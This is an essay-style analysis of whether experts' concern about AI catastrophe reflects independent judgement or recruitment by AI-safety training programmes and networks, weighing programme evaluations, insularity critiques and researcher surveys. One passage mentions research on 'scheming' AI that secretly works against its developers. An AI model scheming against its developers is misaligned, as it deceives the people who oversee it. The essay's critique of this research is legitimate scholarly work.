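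|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside its main figure | 2 |

The first row has not been refuted so far. Ryan Kidd of MATS had good reason to correct it if it was wrong, but he disputed other points in the comments and didn't cite a comparison group. ML4Good, a training organisation outside the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, which had no comparison group either. Better evidence may exist in private, since Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS and never released them. The audit also left out SPARC, the 2015 grants and the doctoral fellowships.

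Without a comparison group, a programme can't separate its effect on people from what they would have done anyway. LASR Labs, another of the 17, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That would be impressive if 30% of similar people who missed the programme did the same, but much less so if 85% did. Thomas-Walters quotes an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp that qualifies its own headline number for the same reason, since the camp draws people who are already interested and may not have needed it.

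MATS publishes more than most programmes. In its survey of alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who said only "possibly", which is a weak claim. The survey seems to be the one that Thomas-Walters discusses, to which 46% of alumni replied. If so, and if every respondent answered the question, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the others would have said.

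She was most struck by another result, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway, so the effect the programme reports may really reflect whom it selects. This is persuasive for the 30%. It is less clear what to make of the rest, since someone deeply worried about AI may still need a stipend to live on.

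Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. By his description, MATS mostly speeds up people who were already heading into safety work. That is reasonable to fund if time is short, but it suggests that few fellows became concerned about AI safety because of MATS.

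Thomas-Walters thinks the missing study would be cheap. The programmes reject most applicants and keep their scores, so a researcher could compare people who just got in with people who just missed. Public profiles would show who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, without a survey. The ranking near the cutoff is close to random. When one senior researcher looked back on 60 junior ones, the two who had done best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

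Kidd had doubts about experiments on admissions because he thought weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time when human-level AI might be only a few years away. But the woman who proposed studying past applicants pointed out that her study wouldn't change who gets in. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a more awkward objection. They expect the best three people in a group of fifteen to have more impact than the other twelve combined, and you learn nothing about those three by comparing the weakest person admitted with the strongest one rejected. She answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, so even if someone runs her study, the effect on the best participants will remain unknown. A single cohort would also be too small, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

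Her design would answer a question about careers. To find out whether the programmes change what people believe, someone would have to ask accepted and rejected applicants, before and after the programme, how likely they think a catastrophe is. If MATS already collects applicants' rankings of AI risks, it may have some of the data from before the programme.

The fellows either were already worried when the programme chose them or learned the view from their teachers. Their agreement is weak evidence in both cases, so the difference might matter little to anyone counting experts.

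### The complaint of insularity

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, see these programmes as part of an "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that this community formed from people drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that community building and research sustain each other.

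They open with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety research on the community's forums. Then she notices that the community that influenced her decisions is also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI. Ethan Perez, the former New York University student, fits the first part of this story well, but none of the five professors fits it closely.

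Someone who hears the same warning from a company engineer, a professor and a government adviser may not realise that all three were in the same reading group ten years earlier.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly concludes from Ahmed and her colleagues' work that a close-knit field relying on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes written rules for sharing methods and reporting failed tests, so that outsiders can challenge the field's claims.

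The critics also belong to a community. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's introduction blames the "ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" for limiting what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). An editor with that view was unlikely to commission a defence of the networks.

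In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed spoke more generously of the people in AI safety than of their ideas. She found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists. In 2019 she met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community. She would like the field's leaders to say publicly what the world stands to lose if they are wrong, including the careers people will have devoted to it. That is a fair request, and it applies equally to people who say there is nothing to worry about.

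She also said that when ChatGPT came out, many sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned. Recruitment can't fully explain that, because they had known the arguments for some time and changed their minds when the technology changed, much as Bengio did.

The academics who complained to Transformer were mostly worried about quality. Language researchers said that newcomers to interpretability ignored the academic conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers have to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in the field isn't enough.

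Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI, which secretly works against its developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They feared that a small, overlapping set of authors, all of whom expected powerful AI soon, would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The researchers took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments.

Of the complaints, this one matters most to the value of expert agreement. A field that recruits heavily can still produce reliable opinions if its members must convince competent sceptics. When the same few people train newcomers, fund them and review their work, a mistake can last a long time before anyone has a reason to look for it.

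### Every new field recruits

The obvious reply is that all fields do this. Transformer concedes that silos and gatekeeping are common among experts, and that academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place. Safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so it isn't surprising that they know one another. Computer science departments weren't offering to train new safety researchers, so someone else had to.

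Ahmed partly agrees. She told Overthink that the community uses think tanks, polls and foundations exactly as their designers intended. She added that John McCarthy, by his own account, coined the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. If a fundraising slogan discredited a field, it would discredit all AI research.

The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that recruitment is sinister or shows the worry to be false, but it is a weaker defence of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. Nobody objects when a cancer institute hires people who want to cure cancer, because nobody doubts that cancer exists. The size of the danger from AI is disputed, so a programme that prefers applicants who already believe in the danger is selecting them for their view on the disputed question. Selecting for mathematical ability, as SPARC did, is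 much less of a problem, even though SPARC's founders clearly hoped that some of the students would come to share their concern.

AI companies also recruit, and they pay far more. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so students have a strong financial reason to build AI and, if they are worried about it, to stop worrying. Anyone who discounts a safety researcher's alarm because a fellowship selected her should also discount a well-paid engineer's confidence.

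## What surveys and interviews show about other AI researchers

Training programmes choose their fellows and journalists choose which professors to quote, so these fellows and professors can't show what ordinary AI researchers think. Researchers whom nobody in the networks picked are a better source, and four studies have tried to sample them.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Sam Bowman was one of its eleven authors. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which Alexander cites against the theory of a corporate plot. *Why do Experts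 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) asked 111 people about their beliefs and how much they knew about AI safety. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers in early 2022 and presented them with the main arguments for AI risk.

| Study | Whom it invited | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, mid-2022 | Anyone with at least two recent papers at the main language-research conferences | 327 of 6,323 (about 5%) |
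| AI Impacts, December 2024 | People who published at six leading AI venues in 2023 | 2,052 of 19,874 (about 10%) |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, plus doctoral students, personal contacts and safety fellows | 111 of 1,090 (about 10%) |
| Gates, early 2022 | Researchers chosen at random from 2021 submissions to two leading conferences, plus five whom others recommended | 97, with a "very low" response rate |

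### Three ways to ask about catastrophe

Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A little over a third of those who took a side agreed. They answered months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost a year before Hinton left Google, so they weren't reacting to either.

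The statement was easy to agree with, though. People could call a catastrophe "plausible" without committing to a probability. They had no neutral option and were told to choose "weakly agree" even if they had only a slight preference. The catastrophe also didn't have to involve extinction or a machine that seeks power. An automated warning system could cause one by mistaking a flock of geese for missiles.

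AI Impacts asks researchers for a probability instead. In its 2023 survey (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), each participant answered one of three versions of the question. The general version asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked only about such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years.

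The average answer to the general version in December 2024 was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled from 5% in 2023, but this overstates the change, since the average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds.

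Even after that rise, the typical respondent thought such a disaster unlikely. The question also covers futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses its power, so quoting these figures as the chance of extinction alone overstates that chance.

Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something nearer. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have done that. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, but only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

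A sceptic could still object that someone who really believed there was a 10% chance of permanent ruin would presumably put it near the top of any list of worries. Some respondents may expect the danger to come more than thirty years from now. Others may not believe the number they wrote down in the way they believe their own experimental results.

### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Forecasts of AI's arrival give that suspicion some support. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Nearly all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a change of wording doesn't explain the trend.

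When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later. In 2022 the gap was more than a century. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are so far apart, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap.

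AI researchers' forecasts of dates can shift by half a century with the wording of the question, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them. Their answers to the risk question seem to depend less on wording. The average across its three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone.

A researcher can expect powerful AI soon and be hopeful about it on balance, yet still think the worst case deserves attention. LeCun shortened his estimate of when it would arrive without becoming alarmed. The later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from such AI more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

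Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### The nine in ten who didn't answer

Most of the people AI Impacts wrote to never replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how common the worry is. For example, if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 34% of the people invited. For the share among those invited to be as low as 10%, worried researchers would need to have been more than nine times as likely to reply.

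The bias could also be in the other direction. If researchers tired of hearing about extinction were twice as likely to reply, the true figure would be about 68%. The survey is therefore good evidence that a sizeable minority of AI authors put the risk at 10% or more, but much weaker evidence that most do.

Self-selection can have a very large effect when taking part requires effort. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% for the audience, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience was a different kind of group and answered more than two years later, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference, but a show of hands at a talk shouldn't be treated as a survey of experts.

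One way to reduce the problem is to leave AI safety out of the invitation. Gates did this, telling researchers that the study was about how they saw AI and the future of their field. However, the email gave the largest benefits and risks of AI as an example of an interview topic, and Gates thought the low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people.

The language survey has its own sampling bias. Respondents from the United States made up 58% of the sample, but Americans are only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Researchers in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Of all respondents, 37% found the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues suspect that their personal networks contributed to the bias. These colleagues included Bowman, who was already writing about catastrophic risk.

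People worried about AI risk ran most of these studies. Field was based at a fellowship for AI safety researchers in Cambridge, and AI Impacts' blog includes a post meant to explain "why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". Few people without an interest in the subject would email 20,000 researchers, but that interest is a reason to look closely at which questions they chose to ask, even though it doesn't make their data wrong.

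AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. This may affect the totals, but it matters less for learning what academics think. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in the summer of 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. These 25 prominent people are not a representative sample of the field, but the difference between the two groups suggests that surveys with more company researchers might find more concern about this risk.

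AI Impacts' latest answers are also from well before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Concern may well have grown since 2024, but this poll is too small to show it.

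### Guesses about colleagues

If extinction was a taboo subject, as Krueger says, AI researchers may have been more worried than their colleagues realised. The language survey is a partial check on this, because Michael and colleagues asked people to predict how many others would agree with each statement.

Researchers were about right in predicting their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for language researchers, and their colleagues expected a fairly even split. So there is no sign that much concern about AGI was going unnoticed in 2022. This fits Krueger's recollection that attitudes had begun to soften by about 2016.

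The match may be partly luck, however. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, and such a guess will be close whenever opinion is evenly divided. The average guess was also near half on several questions where the true figure was not. Respondents guessed that 47% of the field believed existing methods, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any problem in language technology, but only 17% did. They guessed that about 48% considered most research in the field scientifically dubious, but 67% did.

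### Familiar terms and worried people

Field wanted to know whether researchers who dismiss the danger have heard the arguments for it. He asked people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the name for the familiar argument that almost any goal would lead a capable machine to seek power. He found that 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard of it or knew only the name. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which contradicts his detailed results.) For the alignment problem, the figure was 33%.

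These gaps are less serious than they look, since 44% of the academics were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard textbook topic in machine learning. But Field also found that the people who knew least about the safety ideas were the least concerned, and he concluded that anyone trying to communicate AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts.

That advice makes sense if learning the arguments makes people worry, but the same pattern would appear if worry makes people learn the arguments. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers are worried from the start, 80% of the worried ones and 20% of the others read about AI safety, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 38 who read about it, 24 (63%) would be worried, compared with six (about 10%) of the 62 who didn't. Knowledge and concern would be correlated in a survey, even though the reading persuaded nobody.

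Persuasion could produce the same figures. Suppose nobody was worried at first, 38 people read the arguments and 24 of them were convinced, and six others became worried for unrelated reasons. Surveying people once can't show which of the two histories happened.

Joining a safety group could also produce both the knowledge and the concern, since new members learn the group's terms and opinions together. This is more likely to affect Field's results because most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship where he was based. The safety researchers agreed far less than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. But the averages he gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

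Field's test also measures vocabulary, and someone could understand Hinton's argument about control without knowing that it is called instrumental convergence. The term circulates mainly among people who read about AI safety, so the test may measure contact with AI safety networks about as well as it measures knowledge of the arguments.

Of the respondents, 77% agreed with his statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so agreeing with the first doesn't show that someone is alarmed.

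### Taking the arguments to researchers

Gates partly avoided self-selection by taking the arguments to researchers who hadn't asked to hear them. Gates paid the participants for Zoom interviews that lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The researchers gave their views on the alignment problem and on whether a capable system would have reasons to protect itself and gain power.

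Many were not convinced. When Field prepared his own survey, he used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the most common themes into statements for people to rate. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly.

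The objection that the problem is far off has weakened as researchers' own forecasts have shortened. The other two objections are close to LeCun's position, and better chatbots don't settle them.

When Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months after the interviews, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it can't explain the result. This is the best sign in these four studies that the arguments can affect competent researchers who didn't seek them out.

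The half who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become worried. A researcher might report one because he now takes the question seriously, or because he has better reasons for rejecting the argument. The people who answered were also reporting to someone who had paid them and had spent most of an hour explaining the subject. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked for an hour about something else.

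If some of these researchers did come to accept the danger, they didn't discover the argument independently, because they heard it from someone who was trying to interest researchers in it. But they could have rejected it, as many of their colleagues did. On Goldman's account, agreement under those conditions can add evidence, provided the researchers were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones.

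### Matching researchers for skill

None of these studies compares equally skilled researchers with different amounts of contact with the networks, which would bear most directly on whether experts' concern is independent. AI Impacts can show how common the concern is among published authors, but not how many of them first heard the argument from an effective altruist friend, a LessWrong post or a colleague who had read one. By December 2024, many of them must also have heard Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. Open Philanthropy did ask where people had first encountered the ideas in its 2020 survey, but it surveyed only people who were already in the field or might join it.

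A researcher could start by pairing people with the same specialism, a similar publication record and the same number of years since their doctorate, only one of whom has had contact with the networks. If 50% of those with contact and 45% of those without it gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would be hard to argue that the networks are responsible for most of the concern. If the figures were 50% and 15%, either contact makes people worry or people who are already worried seek out the networks. AI Impacts already sends its survey to thousands of authors, so it could collect much of the data by asking when and where they first encountered the argument.

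Michael and colleagues may already have the data for a crude version of the comparison. They gave $10 per respondent to a charity of the respondent's choice, and GiveWell's fund received the most, $1,650. So about 165 of the 480 people who completed the survey chose a charity evaluator closely associated with effective altruism. The comparison would show whether those people were more likely than the rest to think an AI catastrophe plausible. Even a clear difference would be only weak evidence, though, because many people admire GiveWell without having any other tie to the movement.

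Matching can't solve the problem that people partly choose their contacts. Field randomly assigned his participants one of four short passages, which is the right way to measure a text's effect on readers, but a few minutes of reading reveals little about the effect of spending years among friends who share a concern. A better test would use contact that happened more or less by chance. For example, Georgia Tech's effective altruism group began in August 2021, so students who graduated just before then missed its course on AI risk, while similar students a year or two behind them could take it. If enough universities kept records, someone could test whether graduates who became AI researchers were more worried if they overlapped with such a group than if they just missed one.
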